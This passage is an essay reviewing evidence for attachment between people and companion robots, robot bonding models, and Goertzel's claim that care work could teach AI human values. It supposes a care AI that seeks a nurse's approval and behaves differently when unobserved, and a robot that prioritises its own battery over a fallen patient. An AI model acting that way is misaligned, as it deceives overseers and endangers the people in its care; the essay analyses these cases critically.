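Some of the best evidence of regulation comes from a study Wada and Shibata published in 2007, in which they introduced two PARO seals to a care house. According to Khan and Blagrove, residents socialised more over the first month, and tests of stress hormones in their urine improved. But the study had no control group, so any interesting new object might have had the same effect. The Australian trial had a suitable control, the switched-off seal, but measured behaviour instead of hormones. The residents in Wada and Shibata's study shared the two seals, and nobody tested whether any resident depended on a particular seal. Khan and Blagrove classify the result as non-specific regulation.

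A 2023 study by Imamura and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that a companion robot's calming effect depends on a person's relationship with it. Contact with the robot lowered cortisol in owners and non-owners alike. If the relationship mattered, owners should have benefited more. However, the researchers did not test whether the two groups' responses were equivalent, so they may have missed a real difference. Owners had higher levels of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, but people with more oxytocin might be more likely to buy a robot in the first place.

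Nozawa and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing whether a robot can be a safe haven. Families had a robot at home for seven days, and the researchers recorded heart activity while mother and child were apart and when they reunited. Children touched the robot more during the separation, as they would if they were seeking comfort from it. But the study only compared children who had a robot with children who had none, without offering anyone a second, identical robot. A child whose mother has left may reach for whatever toy is closest. Seven days is also too short to rule out the effect of novelty. Khan and Blagrove classify this result as non-specific regulation too, although the paper's title uses the words "bonding" and "safe haven".

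The evidence that these bonds last is much stronger. *The robot that stayed* (Zhao and McEwen, 2025) revisited 19 Toronto-area families who, four years earlier, had used Luka, a tabletop robot that reads picture books aloud. The children were now seven to ten and had outgrown its lessons, but 18 families still had the robot. One nine-year-old said that Luka was "kind of like my little brother". Some parents kept it charged because they felt uncomfortable letting its battery die.

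Families can keep a robot without seeking its company. Use had fallen sharply after the first year, and 11 families valued Luka partly as a reminder of the child's early years. Khan and Blagrove classify the relationship as an affectional tie. They say distress at separation could not be observed because no interruption occurred, but Zhao and McEwen report an interruption. When a family let the battery run out, their son cried, "He's dead! We killed him!" and calmed down once the robot restarted. This is one mother's recollection, but it describes the kind of distress the procedure covers.

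The best evidence of selectivity comes from owners of the robot dog AIBO. After Sony withdrew support in 2014, some owners paid other firms to keep their dogs running instead of getting a newer model. Khan and Blagrove call this an affiliative preference. Paying to keep a robot is more convincing evidence than telling an interviewer that it is irreplaceable. But the newer model was not identical, and some owners may just have preferred the old design. Bomb-disposal operators have reportedly refused functionally identical replacements and asked for their own robots back from repair. Those refusals are a closer test of selectivity, but researchers learned of them from interviews after the event.

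Khan and Blagrove conclude that no human-robot pair in the literature has been shown to have both selectivity and regulation. The studies with the strongest bodily evidence are not the ones with the strongest evidence of a relationship. None of the studies they classified established an attachment. They examined a representative set of studies and did not search systematically, so they could have missed a counterexample. Most of the gaps are tests that nobody ran, so it is unknown whether people would pass them.

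They apply their own procedure unevenly. They found no relationship to classify in a study that placed a robot in a toddler classroom for more than five months, because its researchers had not assessed distress at separation or emotional significance. Yet they credit vacuum-cleaner owners with an affectional tie, although that study included no interruption. If they always required all the marks of a tie, as their rules say, several of the affectional ties they list would no longer qualify.

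### Are the criteria too strict?

Mitchell and Jeon accept that Ainsworth's criteria identify the deepest and most supportive relationships. But they object to applying the criteria strictly to robots, because most people's ties to robots are weaker and would be excluded from research. They prefer to treat attachment as a spectrum from weak to strong.

Khan and Blagrove agree that weak ties are the most common, but would rather give them their own names. A single scale makes sense only if the parts of a relationship rise and fall together, and research on animals suggests that they depend on separate mechanisms. A woman who talks to her robot for three hours a day but always calls the night carer when she feels ill would score high on engagement and zero on security, and her family would learn nothing useful from an average of the two. Khan and Blagrove also note that Mitchell and Jeon had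 to pool studies of attachment, bonds, rapport, friendship and companionship, so their review did not measure any one thing.

Khan once took a view closer to Mitchell and Jeon's. In *Towards Operationalizing Social Bonding in Human-Robot Dyads* (2023), Khan proposed that if a robot reduced someone's stress more and more over time, this would indicate both a bond and its relative strength. The proposal did not require a comparison with an identical robot, so a person who was only getting used to robots could have been counted as bonded.

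For a care home, separate names for these ties are more useful than a spectrum. If a resident merely likes her robot, staff can find her another pastime when it breaks, but if she seeks it out whenever she is frightened, someone needs to be available to comfort her, even at night. Mitchell and Jeon are still right that weak ties deserve study. If any robot seal can calm a resident, her comfort is more secure than a bonded resident's, because the home can replace a broken seal.

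### When the robot goes away

Companies can end these relationships without meaning to. Embodied, which made the children's companion robot Moxie, struggled even as the robot reached more homes. Longreads (2026), summarising an article by Sara Harrison in MIT Technology Review, describes the growing use of such robots with autistic and other neurodivergent children. Harrison asks what happens to a child when a robot friend suddenly stops working and "dies". Moxie's owners faced this question when Embodied shut down.

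Khan and Blagrove argue that losing a companion robot differs from most bereavements. If a company retires the robot's software, every user can lose their companion at the same moment, with no illness or gradual parting to prepare them and no chance of a reunion. People may also hide their grief because they expect others to find it silly. In a care home, several residents could be upset on the same day, and staff would have to comfort them all.

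The small Japanese study *Long-term effect of the absence of a companion robot on older adults* (Yamazaki, Nishio and colleagues, 2023) followed older people after researchers took their robots away. The researchers had first placed the robot, RoBoHoN, with 13 people for one to four months. The participants' average age was 83, and 12 lived alone in their own homes. RoBoHoN could chat, sing, dance with its arms and wish them good night.

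Participants' average agreement with the statement "I feel lonely" rose from 1.77 on a five-point scale when the researchers collected the robots to 2.77 two months later. The participants still felt just as close to the robot, and none regretted having had it. In interviews, nine said their loneliness after the robot left had lasted between a day and a week, three said a month or longer, and one reported no loneliness.

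These answers are hard to reconcile, because if most people had recovered within a week, average loneliness should not have been higher after two months. Other things in their lives may have made them lonelier, but without a control group nobody can tell. Participants may also have played down their feelings in the interviews, as Khan and Blagrove would predict.

One woman in a nursing home fared much worse than the rest. She had screamed and yelled every day before the robot came, and her carer reported that she did so more often after it was removed, especially at night. The carer had not noticed how much the robot calmed her until it was gone. She did not want it back if someone was going to take it away again.

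The study may have missed some of the people who would have suffered most from losing their robot. Yamazaki and colleagues excluded three others who bought a new RoBoHoN when the researchers took theirs away, because they had no period without a robot. These purchases also cast some doubt on the idea of a selective bond, since the three were apparently willing to accept another unit of the same type, though they may not have been able to keep the original.

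Khan and Blagrove warn that replacing a broken robot, which many companies would see as the obvious remedy, will not help if the tie is selective, because the person's history is with her own robot and a new one of the same model does not share it. On their account, her body has come to expect that robot's presence and has to cope with stress without it when the robot goes. She may not know this. She could truthfully say that she enjoys having the robot around without realising that she sleeps better when it is in the room, and the company's records of how often she talks to it would not show this either.

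But a robot's history can be copied, so the remedy depends on what she is attached to. If it is the robot's character, a new body with the old memories might be enough, but she could lose her companion to a software update that changed its personality, even though the machine was the same. Users of the companion app Replika have described such a loss after an update. If she is attached to the machine itself, like an AIBO owner who wants the same worn dog back, copied memories will not console her.

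### A trial that could settle the matter

To find out which of these is true, researchers could give each volunteer a robot for several months and then set a stressful task, such as giving a speech to strangers. On different days, each volunteer would do the task alone, with her own robot, with an identical robot without her history, and with an identical robot with a copy of that history. Khan and Blagrove suggest most of these comparisons, but nobody has yet run them all in one experiment. The invented figures below show how much the volunteers' heart rates might rise, in beats per minute, under three explanations.

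| Company during the speech | Any robot calms her | The familiar character calms her | Only her own robot calms her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Identical robot, no history | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| Identical robot, copied history | 12 | 12 | 18 |
| Her own robot | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The first pattern would be non-specific regulation. The last would support an affective social bond if the volunteers also chose their own robot when offered all three and met the criteria for a tie. The middle pattern is harder to classify because it would pass a simple comparison with a blank robot, but Khan and Blagrove expect a selective bond to survive even when another robot has the same history. The middle pattern would still be good for users, because a company could replace a broken robot without breaking the tie.

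Researchers would have to tell the volunteers truthfully which robot was theirs, because a person can't prefer her own robot over one that looks and behaves exactly like it unless she knows which is hers. Researchers could also give the same volunteers the puzzle task to test for a secure base, and look for distress at separation during a planned maintenance break.

The Kabochan trial took a robot away from residents with dementia and later brought it back, but did not include these comparisons. *Social robot for older adults with cognitive decline* notes that the study did not specify how many robots it used, so the trial cannot show whether residents responded to one in particular.

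Testing for a bond is difficult because an adequate trial must first let one form and then interrupt it. A participant who consents before meeting the robot cannot know how she will feel about losing it, so Khan and Blagrove want researchers to ask for consent again before any separation. They also want the robot's final removal to be a planned part of the study. Repeatedly asking people about the relationship is also risky, because it may encourage feelings they would not otherwise have had.

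Khan and Blagrove strongly advise against deliberately separating children, care-home residents and other vulnerable people from their robots. The full trial would therefore have to start with healthy adults, and its results might not apply to a resident with dementia who cannot tell her robot from another. But robots in care homes break down anyway. A home could record such a resident's usual sleep and agitation for a few weeks, then lend her an identical robot when hers goes away for repair. This could show whether the substitute worked, without anyone taking her robot away for research.

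## Can a robot form a bond with a person?

Researchers could also reverse the trial with identical robots by keeping the robot and changing the person. If a robot had a bond with Ann, a care-home resident, it would respond differently when somebody else gave it the same hug. The robot would need a lasting preference for Ann, an internal state that her presence regulates, and behaviour that depends on both. These requirements mirror those for a human bond, but they are easier to check in a robot because an engineer can read its state from its memory instead of estimating it from cortisol or heart rate. Meeting them would not settle whether the robot feels anything.

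### A score for every face

Groove X, the Japanese company that makes Lovot, advertises that the robot grows attached to people who treat it kindly. A preference like this takes very little software. Imagine a robot that keeps a score, a, for every face it knows. Each score starts at 0, and after each encounter the robot applies this rule:

a ← a + 0.1(r − a)

Here r is 1 if the person hugged the robot and 0 if they snubbed it. The robot then rolls towards whoever in the room has the highest score.

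Ann's first hug raises her score to 0.1 and her second to 0.19. After ten hugs it is 0.65, and ten snubs then reduce it to 0.23. In general, n hugs from zero give 1 − 0.9ⁿ, and n snubs multiply the score by 0.9ⁿ. The preference is selective, because Ann's hugs don't change anyone else's score, and it fades if she starts snubbing the robot. The order also matters. If the ten snubs had come first, her score would have stayed at zero until the hugs began, and she would have finished on 0.65.

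The preference is easily lost. If Ann spent two weeks in hospital and another resident hugged the robot 11 times, that resident would score 0.69, and the robot would roll past Ann when she came back. If the designer also counted every day without a hug as a snub, a daughter who hugged the robot each Sunday would never score above about 0.19, while a cleaner who hugged it daily would approach 1.

Lovot's software may be far more elaborate, but it doesn't need to be to produce the behaviour that Groove X advertises. The robot that had to choose between chatting and inviting a resident to lunch used the same rule, and nobody would take its choice as a sign of fondness.

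### Imprinting on a caregiver

Some engineers have drawn on the behaviour of birds to give robots a more durable preference. In 1935 Konrad Lorenz described how young birds become attached to a person or object they meet in their first days, and follow it. Lola Cañamero and her colleagues have worked on robot versions since the mid-2000s, and Cañamero, Blanchard and Nadel's *Attachment bonds for Human-like Robots* (2006) is among the early papers. In one model, Blanchard and Cañamero programmed a robot to follow, then let it imprint on a caregiver and adapt through a history of "distress" and "comfort" responses.

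Hiolle and Cañamero (2007), in *Developing Sensorimotor Associations Through Attachment Bonds*, left the robot to work out the following for itself. They switched on a wheeled robot called Koala while an experimenter stood in front of it. For a short time neither moved, and the robot stored the readings of its infrared distance sensors. From then on it calculated an error:

error = stored reading − current reading

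The robot stayed still while the error was close to zero. When the experimenter moved, the robot tried going forwards or backwards. If a move reduced the error, the software strengthened the link between that move and the situation, such as "too close", and if the error grew, the software weakened the link.

The robot learned to back away when the experimenter came too close, and returned to the right distance faster the second time. A sudden approach briefly weakened what it had learned. When Hiolle and Cañamero also let it turn, it sometimes swung from left to right to reach its position, or got stuck rolling backwards and forwards.

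The experimenter does regulate something inside this robot, since the error depends on where he stands. The stored reading also lasts, because its learning rate falls over time and the reading becomes fixed once the rate drops below 0.001, after 4,000 time steps with the published settings. But the robot has stored only a distance. If a colleague or a chair had been in the experimenter's place, the sensors could have given much the same reading and the robot would have stayed where it was. A robot that stored a face this way would have a different problem, because it would be permanently attached to whoever switched it on, who in a care home would often be a technician.

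The formula behind the hug score appears in this robot as well. Hiolle and Cañamero used it to smooth the robot's changes of speed.

### A robot that calls for comfort

Later models contain something closer to stress. Hiolle, Lewis and Cañamero (2014), in *Arousal regulation and affective adaptation to human responsiveness by a robot*, describe a "baby" robot that explores unfamiliar surroundings. Its arousal is a number that rises when it senses something new or something that does not fit what it has learned. At low arousal the robot moves on and explores, at medium arousal it stays with whatever is in front of it, and at high arousal it calls for a person's attention. If someone comes into view or touches it, this counts as comfort and lowers its arousal, so the robot goes back to exploring. If nobody responds for long enough, its arousal still falls, but slowly.

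A caregiver therefore affects what the robot learns as well as how aroused it is. Hiolle and colleagues suggest that a person could deliberately respond more at some times than others to steer the robot towards the parts of its surroundings that are useful to know about. They compared a "needy" robot, which often asks for help, with an "independent" one, and then built a robot that shifts between the two according to how its caregiver responds. A tired caregiver can ignore this adaptive robot for a while.

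In *Eliciting Caregiving Behavior in Dyadic Human-Robot Attachment-Like Interactions*, Hiolle, Cañamero and colleagues put a similar model into Sony's robot dog AIBO and let it roam on a children's play mat. Comfort from the caregiver had a large influence on what the robot learned. In a second experiment, adults met a needy AIBO and an independent one. They recognised which was which, gave the needy one more care and preferred it. This could be commercially useful to robot makers, because a robot that calls for attention more often may get more affection, whether or not the attention affects anything inside it.

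People regulate the robot's state in these models, but the robot calls to any human present and does not require comfort from a particular person. An engineer could easily add that requirement. Suppose the robot with the hug scores also has an arousal level, which a loud noise raises to 10, and that it explores again once the level falls to 4. The level falls by 2 a minute when the robot is alone and by 2 + 8a a minute when someone is with it, where a is that person's score.

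| Who is with the robot | Score | Time until it explores again |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 180 seconds |
| A stranger | 0 | 180 seconds |
| Ann, after ten hugs | 0.65 | 50 seconds |
| Ann, after ten hugs and ten snubs | 0.23 | 94 seconds |

This invented robot has a preference for Ann, a state that she regulates better than a stranger does, and behaviour that depends on both. Its preference can still change easily, but a designer could prevent that by freezing the scores after the first few months. The robot might then do well in the Strange Situation, a test in which researchers leave an infant with a stranger and watch how the infant responds when the caregiver returns. Hiolle and Cañamero, following earlier work by Kaplan, mention this test as a way to study robots' attachments. The test reveals something about an infant that nobody can observe directly, but a pass by this robot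 would only confirm that the formula works as its author intended.

### Simulated hormones

A group at the Carlos III University of Madrid has built the most developed model of a robot's side of the relationship. The group's robot, Mini, leads older people in games and mental exercises. In *Human-robot pair-bonding from a neuroendocrine perspective* (2024), Maroto-Gómez, Bueno-Adrada and colleagues gave Mini simulated levels of oxytocin, vasopressin and dopamine, three substances involved in bonding in mammals. The levels change with the time of day and the social events the robot detects. If a user is kind to Mini, it starts games and conversations with that user more often. Mistreatment makes the relationship deteriorate and end in rejection.

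Khan and Blagrove call this model promising, and it combines more of the necessary parts than the other models. Contact with a particular user changes the robot's state, which in turn changes how the robot behaves towards that user.

The evidence for the model is weaker. In a study with 22 people, Maroto-Gómez and colleagues compared the hormonal Mini with a Mini that chose its behaviour at random. Participants rated the hormonal version higher on attachment and social presence, two of the five things measured. But the random robot took no notice of what the user did, and a robot using the hug score might also have been rated above it, so the study cannot show that simulating hormones helped. The ratings also measure how people saw the robot, not whether it had bonded with anyone. Bonding was not the group's only aim. In Advanced Science News' *Robots with involuntary behaviors seem more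 natural*, the team explained that a robot has to simulate natural behaviour so that people will trust it and use it often.

The names of the hormones can also make a model sound more lifelike than it is. Quartz's *Scientists believe they’ve nailed the combination that could help robots feel love* describes a robot by the engineer Hooman Samani with digital ghrelin, which makes it seek a charger as hunger makes an animal seek food, and digital oxytocin for trust, empathy and love. The digital ghrelin tracks something real, the battery's charge, but oxytocin's role is less clear even in animals. According to Neuroscience News' *Friendship Chemistry*, recent studies of prairie voles suggest that it affects whom the animals are social with more than how social they are. Voles without its effects still form lasting bonds with their mates, though they take longer. A variable named oxytocin that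 makes a robot friendlier to everyone would not reproduce that selectivity.

*Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory, Mental Imagery* (Reser, 2022) proposes something similar for AI in general. Reser argues that solitary mammals have fewer oxytocin receptors in the brain's reward regions and so find social signals less interesting. An AI with a comparable system would be rewarded for friendly interaction with people, which would motivate it to continue. But this reward is close to the engagement score that kept a resident talking in her room when she could have been at lunch. It would make the AI sociable, but the AI would need something more for one particular person to matter to it.

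### Why most care robots leave the loop open

When two animals bond, contact releases hormones in both, and these hormones make them seek more contact. Khan and Blagrove describe this as a feedback loop and say the loop stays open with robots. The robot gives cues that affect a person's body, such as a prompt response or a turn of the head, but it has no regulatory system that the person alters in return.

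That is slightly too broad, because stroking does alter PARO's internal states, but nothing in their design makes them respond more to one resident than another. Other robots have the opposite gap. Mía, a robot rabbit from the same Madrid university, identifies people by their voices and creates a new profile when it hears a stranger. According to UC3M's *Robotic pet rabbit created that recognizes who hugs it by their voice* (2026), older people with cognitive decline are trying it out at the city's day centres, and its developers want it to start calming behaviours automatically when it recognises someone who tends to be restless. The benefits they describe are all for the person. The rabbit can use this kind of recognition to choose whom to calm without having any internal state that the person could calm in return.

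A robot that runs on a language model can tell Ann "I missed you" when she returns from hospital. In a typical design, the model runs only when someone speaks to the robot or a sensor triggers it, so nothing in the robot was worse off while she was away. A family wondering whether the robot had bonded with her could ask the maker which of the robot's variables changed during her absence and how that changed its behavior.

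*From First Contact to Bonding* describes a welcome sequence for the robot Mini that uses persuasion techniques, levels and challenges to keep people engaged. The word "bonding" can hide the fact that all of these act on the user.

Makers have good reasons to leave the loop open. The cues can comfort people without a closed loop. Staff would have to spend time calming a robot that became stressed, and a robot with a favourite would have less time for the other residents. The worst case is a robot that, like the hormonal Mini, turns away from people who mistreat it. One resident in Wright's study kept trying to pull off PARO's fur. If PARO had turned away from her, she would have lost its company because of her illness.

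There is also an argument for letting a person's responses regulate the robot's internal state. Hiolle and colleagues warn that a robot with too much independence may adapt badly to people and behave "selfishly", and a robot that depends on a caregiver's responses has a built-in reason to pay attention to her. Khan and Blagrove leave open whether a person's bond would be different if the robot reciprocated. Researchers could test this by giving some people a robot whose state they really regulate and others a robot that plays back the same behaviour on a schedule.

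### Does anything matter to the robot?

Even with a closed loop, the robot's arousal is only a number, which could stay at 10 for a year without harming the robot. Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio address this problem in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). Homeostasis is the regulation that keeps a living thing's temperature, energy and chemistry within the limits it needs to survive. Man and Damasio argue that feelings are how a creature with a mind experiences the state of its body, and that they give it a reason to prefer one outcome to another. Designers choose a machine's goals, so the machine has nothing of its own to gain or lose when it succeeds or fails.

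Some researchers propose building robots that have to keep themselves in working order. They would build the robots from soft materials, which are easier to damage than metal, and spread sensors through them to detect the damage. They think a robot that had to look after itself might develop an equivalent of feelings and begin to care about what it does.

On this view, Samani's charger-seeking robot is a start, but running out of battery does it little harm. It restarts when someone plugs it in, as the Toronto boy who thought his Luka was dead found out. An engineer could put more at stake by making high arousal overheat the motors and wear them out, so that Ann's visits would prolong the robot's working life. A sceptic will point out that a careful driver prolongs the life of a car, and the car doesn't care about the driver. Man and Damasio can reply that a car doesn't sense its own condition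 and act to protect itself, whereas a robot could. The sceptic may still doubt that the robot feels anything, and there is no agreed test for that.

Having a condition to maintain, such as its battery charge, is also not enough for a robot to form a bond. Solitary animals regulate their bodies all their lives without forming attachments. In a care robot, the need to maintain itself could even put the resident at risk. If the battery is nearly flat when Ann falls, a robot that puts its own survival first will go to its charger instead of helping her.

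Functionalist philosophers think a mental state is defined by what causes it, what it leads to and how it interacts with other states, not by what it is made of. On this view, software with the right organisation could be fond of someone without having a fragile body. Functionalists need not accept that the robot with the hug scores qualifies, though. A woman's fondness for her friend affects what she remembers, what she plans for Sunday, whom she defends in an argument and how she grieves, whereas Ann's score affects only where the robot rolls and how soon it explores. Man and Damasio can agree with much of this, since they also think a machine could qualify, but they disagree with many functionalists about whether the right organisation has to include a body at risk.

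Writers on nursing divide more sharply over whether a robot can care. *The Increasing Centrality of Robotic Technology in the Context of Nursing Care*, a review of the ethics literature, reports Robson's 2019 argument, based on Alasdair MacIntyre's philosophy, that robots cannot care because they cannot be moral agents, however advanced they become. *Robots and Robotics in Nursing* cites the nursing theorists Boykin and Schoenhofer, for whom people are caring because they are human. On that definition, robots cannot be caring, and no discovery about how they work could change the answer. Robson's argument is more open to debate, because one can ask what moral agency requires and whether a machine could have it.

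*Compassionate Care with Autonomous AI Humanoid Robots in Future Healthcare Delivery* describes Tetsuya Tanioka's model, which sets a much lower standard. Under this model, a robot's compassionate care is intentional when it furthers communication between the robot and a person, and robots show an "intent to care" by adapting what they do to the people they meet. This standard is too low, because a sales chatbot also adapts to its customer and keeps the conversation going.

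Part of the disagreement comes from the word "care", which can mean looking after someone or being concerned about what happens to them. A night nurse can turn a patient gently and notice a pressure sore without being fond of him, and a bed that turns him on schedule does some of the same work without any concern for him. A nurse who was fond of him might also come back after her shift to see how he was. A robot could return to check on a patient too, because of a timer, a high score or a rule about falls, and the patient's family would have to look at its software to find out which.

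## Could care work teach an AI to value people?

Ben Goertzel, a former chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, which makes the humanoid Sophia, argues in an undated essay for the company that robots could come to value people by living and working among them. He expects a "Technological Singularity", when AI overtakes human intelligence, and worries that such an AI might do things most people find immoral. He writes that releasing large numbers of robots that bond with people and keep learning "may be one of our best chances to save humanity".

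### The argument behind Sophia and Grace

Goertzel's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human values are too complex for anyone to write down as a list of rules.
2. An AI can absorb them by sharing emotional situations with people who are deciding what matters.
3. Robots that people bond with will meet many such situations in homes and hospitals.
4. Engineers can copy what one robot learns to all the others.
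5. The first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, will grow partly out of practical systems like these.
6. Putting many such robots into the world therefore makes it more likely that advanced AI will keep human values.

The step about AGI comes from another of his works, *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021). There he predicts that the first human-level AI will combine many components, some from ordinary practical projects, so the ethics of those projects may carry over to it.

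Few people would dispute that values are hard to write down, and Goertzel notes that philosophers have produced a whole literature of objections to concise moral systems. But an AI may not need a body to learn values, although Goertzel thinks that sharing situations with people is the only way to teach them, apart from linking AI to people's brains. In the title of a 2023 article, listed in the references of *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), he claims that AI "now predicts human ethical judgments quite well". The language models of that time had learned mostly from text.

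A robot would still see things that nobody types. Goertzel imagines one watching a child whose cat has dragged an injured bird home, or a parent whose son has just hit his sister. He argues that a phone spends much of the day in a pocket and that people don't feel it shares their world. He plans to use eye contact, mirroring and a likeable character to draw people into sharing such moments with the robot.

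David Hanson puts more weight on design. In an interview with Jewell (2018) for the World Intellectual Property Organization, he said that robots with human-like bodies could learn much as babies do, but that engineers also have to "wire the system" to represent values such as the long-term survival of humans and other life. He used the programmer's maxim "garbage in; garbage out" to warn about biased data.

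Grace, a nursing robot built on Sophia's hardware, applied the idea to elder care. *Awakening Health Launches Humanoid Robot Healthcare Assistant Named Grace* reports that Hanson Robotics and the AI developer Singularity Studio formed a joint venture during the COVID-19 pandemic to make it. By 2022 Grace was in two elder-care pilots. *Robot Grace to Make Personal Appearance at AMMG Conference* (Morris, 2022) describes them as an opportunity to teach AI systems in a setting where compassion and ethics are central. Goertzel told AI for Good, a United Nations programme, that people should ask what an AI does as well as who owns it, and gave Grace as his own answer.

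### A patient telephones her son

In Goertzel's example, a hospital robot watches an elderly patient tell a relative something delusional on the phone. A nurse asks the robot to explain, calmly and firmly, what is real and what is a delusion. Goertzel says the AI will learn about human values from both the patient and the nurse.

It is hard to say which values an AI would learn from care work. Suppose a patient tells her son that someone has stolen her purse, and the robot tells her that nobody has. She cries, then goes quiet, and the nurse thanks the robot. The AI could conclude that truth matters more than comfort, that quiet patients are better than upset ones, that nurses outrank patients, or that old people's complaints of theft are false. All of these fit what happened. If somebody really does steal her purse next month, an AI that has drawn the last conclusion will help the thief by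 dismissing her complaint.

The people involved may also want different things. Many dementia specialists advise responding to the worry behind a delusion instead of arguing with it, perhaps by helping her look for the purse. The table gives invented ratings out of 10 for three responses, then averages them in different ways. "Mostly nurse" means that the nurse supplies 80% of the feedback, the patient 10%, and the son and the robot's owner 5% each. "Mostly patient" swaps the nurse's and patient's shares.

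| Response | Nurse | Patient | Son | Owner | Equal weights | Mostly nurse | Mostly patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell her nobody took it | 9 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5.50 | 7.95 | 3.05 |
| Agree that it was theft | 1 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 7.60 |
| Help her look for it | 6 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 6.50 | 6.15 | 6.85 |

With equal weights, the robot helps the patient look. If most of the feedback comes from the nurse, who is on the ward all day, the robot corrects her. If it comes mainly from a camera pointed at the patient's face, the robot agrees that there was a theft, and her son gets a frightening call. Everyone's values are the same in every column. Someone has to decide whose reactions count and by how much, and that decision is a written rule about values, which Goertzel wanted to avoid.

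The feedback also rewards the robot for being liked. The patient smiles when the robot agrees with her, the nurse thanks it for doing as she asked, and the owner is pleased if the hospital renews the contract. Hanson told Jewell that he wants AI to activate a "dopamine-reward cycle" in people so that they seek truth and the greater good. An AI with that ability could also make people want more of its company.

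Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, argues that people work out what they value by putting a concern into words, committing themselves to it and acting on it together, so values don't exist ready-made for an AI to collect. The nurse and the son may not know what they think about correcting her until they have tried it and then talked about it. If the robot makes every such decision, they lose those chances to work out what they value, and the robot has less to learn from them.

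### From understanding people to valuing them

Someone can understand people well without caring about them. A swindler who targets pensioners has to know what frightens and flatters them, and he may read them better than a tired nurse does. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a more general claim, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that essentially any level of intelligence is compatible with any type of goal, so a system doesn't automatically gain good goals as it gets smarter. Rousse quotes the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote more bluntly in 1979 that "computers don't give a damn".

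The orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible, so Goertzel could reply that an AI which learns among kind people will probably turn out kind. Children learn their values largely by living with others, but they are born able to feel pain and to want comfort, and an AI may not have these capacities. It is also hard to tell from an AI's good behaviour what it has learned to want.

Imagine one AI that aims at the patient's welfare and another that aims at the nurse's approval. As long as the nurse approves of whatever is good for the patient, both do the same things. An engineer who wants to know which of them she has can use Bayes' rule:

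new odds = old odds × (chance of this behaviour if the AI values the patient ÷ chance if it wants approval)

If an AI that values its patient and one that only wants approval would behave identically while a nurse watches, the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is 1. An observer who started at even odds would still be at even odds after a thousand nights of good care. One night when the nurse is away is more informative. Suppose an AI that values the patient would check on her 90% of the time when unobserved, and one that wants approval would do so only 10% of the time. A single check then moves the odds to nine to one that the AI values the patient, provided it does not suspect that someone will read the log.

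Goertzel has made a similar point. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) describes a successor to the AI framework used in Sophia. It reports that, after some experiments, he said people's main ethical problem is putting their own or their tribe's interests first, rather than not knowing what is right. The title of another of his 2023 articles says that ChatGPT "excels at emulating anti-morality". If an AI can already predict what people think is right and can also imitate the opposite, more examples of human values will not be enough. *OpenCog Hyperon* also suggests giving early AGI compassionate work, but this can help only if the work changes the AI's goals.

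In an assistance game, the designers build in the motive to help, and the robot only has to learn what the person wants. Goertzel expects a robot to gain both the motive and the knowledge of what people want through experience.

### A million robots with the same lesson

Goertzel imagines millions of robots in billions of situations, all sharing their lessons through an online "mindcloud". He argues that robots can pass on ethical insights directly, while people can do so only slowly and awkwardly through language. He is right that copying is easy, but it is harder to know whether a million robots would learn better values than one.

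They would if their mistakes were independent. Suppose each robot estimates how much patients mind correction, on a scale from 0 to 100. Its estimate has a random error of about 10 points and a fixed error of 3 points that it shares with every other robot, perhaps because their cameras all misread wrinkled faces. If engineers average the estimates of n robots, the typical error is:

√(10² ÷ n + 3²)

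This is 10.4 points for one robot, 3.2 for a hundred and 3.0 for a million. Nearly all the benefit comes from the first hundred robots, and averaging never removes the shared error. An average can also hide disagreement. If patients in one country want gentle correction and patients in another want the robot not to intervene, the average describes neither group.

The mindcloud would run on SingularityNET, a decentralised network that Goertzel founded with Hanson and others, so that no government or company could suppress the AI or take it over. Lifeboat Foundation's *Why We’re Making the Grace Humanoid Eldercare Robot* reposts his reply to the comedian Russell Brand's criticism of the project, in which he said that SingularityNET gives control to the people who train and use the AI. This protects them from a bad owner, but it also makes it harder for anyone to correct all the robots if they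 have learned something harmful.

He has kept this view. In a debate with the critic Liron Shapira, Goertzel argued that AGI is more likely to benefit humanity if people develop it openly and without central control. He rejected the warning of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that anyone who builds superhuman AI will kill everyone. They are pessimistic partly because of the problem the engineer faced. They think training an AI to behave well does not reliably give it the goals its trainers intended.

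### Do these robots learn from their work?

Copying matters only if a robot's experience changes its software. Hanson Robotics says that Sophia is "continuously learning from her interactions with humans, especially feelings like empathy and compassion", and that she knows which expression to use without programming. Morris instead describes Sophia's dialogue as coming from a decision tree, a branching set of prepared replies. The steps of a typical encounter, as described in *A Neuro Symbolic Humanlike Arm Controller for Sophia the Robot* (2020), don't require the robot to learn anything. Software detects a face, makes the robot smile and meet the person's eyes, turns speech into text and sends the text to a language system.

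People often say a robot has learned when it has only remembered something. Robin, a robot with the voice of a seven-year-old girl, worked in 30 American health facilities by September 2025. The mother of a boy called Luca told Fortune (2025) that his face lit up when Robin greeted him by name at their second meeting, because it had remembered him. Storing Luca's name improves Robin's next conversation with him but does not change how it treats a child it has never met.

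Other robots adjust to the person without learning values. The New Hampshire robot mostly follows set protocols, though UNH, the university running the tests, says that in some cases the AI recognises patterns and offers support on its own. ElliQ's maker sought a patent on software that adjusts the timing of the robot's suggestions. Such adjustments could make a robot better company for one user without changing its goals.

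When a robot runs on a language model, the model is normally fixed, so conversations don't change it. But the manufacturer can save conversations and use them to train a later version, which is the most realistic form of Goertzel's plan. The manufacturer's staff would then choose which conversations to keep and which replies to reward, and a patient's values would influence the model only through those choices.

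### What the Loving AI study measured

Goertzel's essay presents the Loving AI project as a step towards his goal. In the project, the robot Sophia led people through meditation, listening and eye-gazing exercises. In *Loving AI* (2017), Goertzel, Mossbridge and colleagues first reported on a pilot in Hong Kong. It had ten participants and no matched controls, and they called its results "preliminary and inconclusive".

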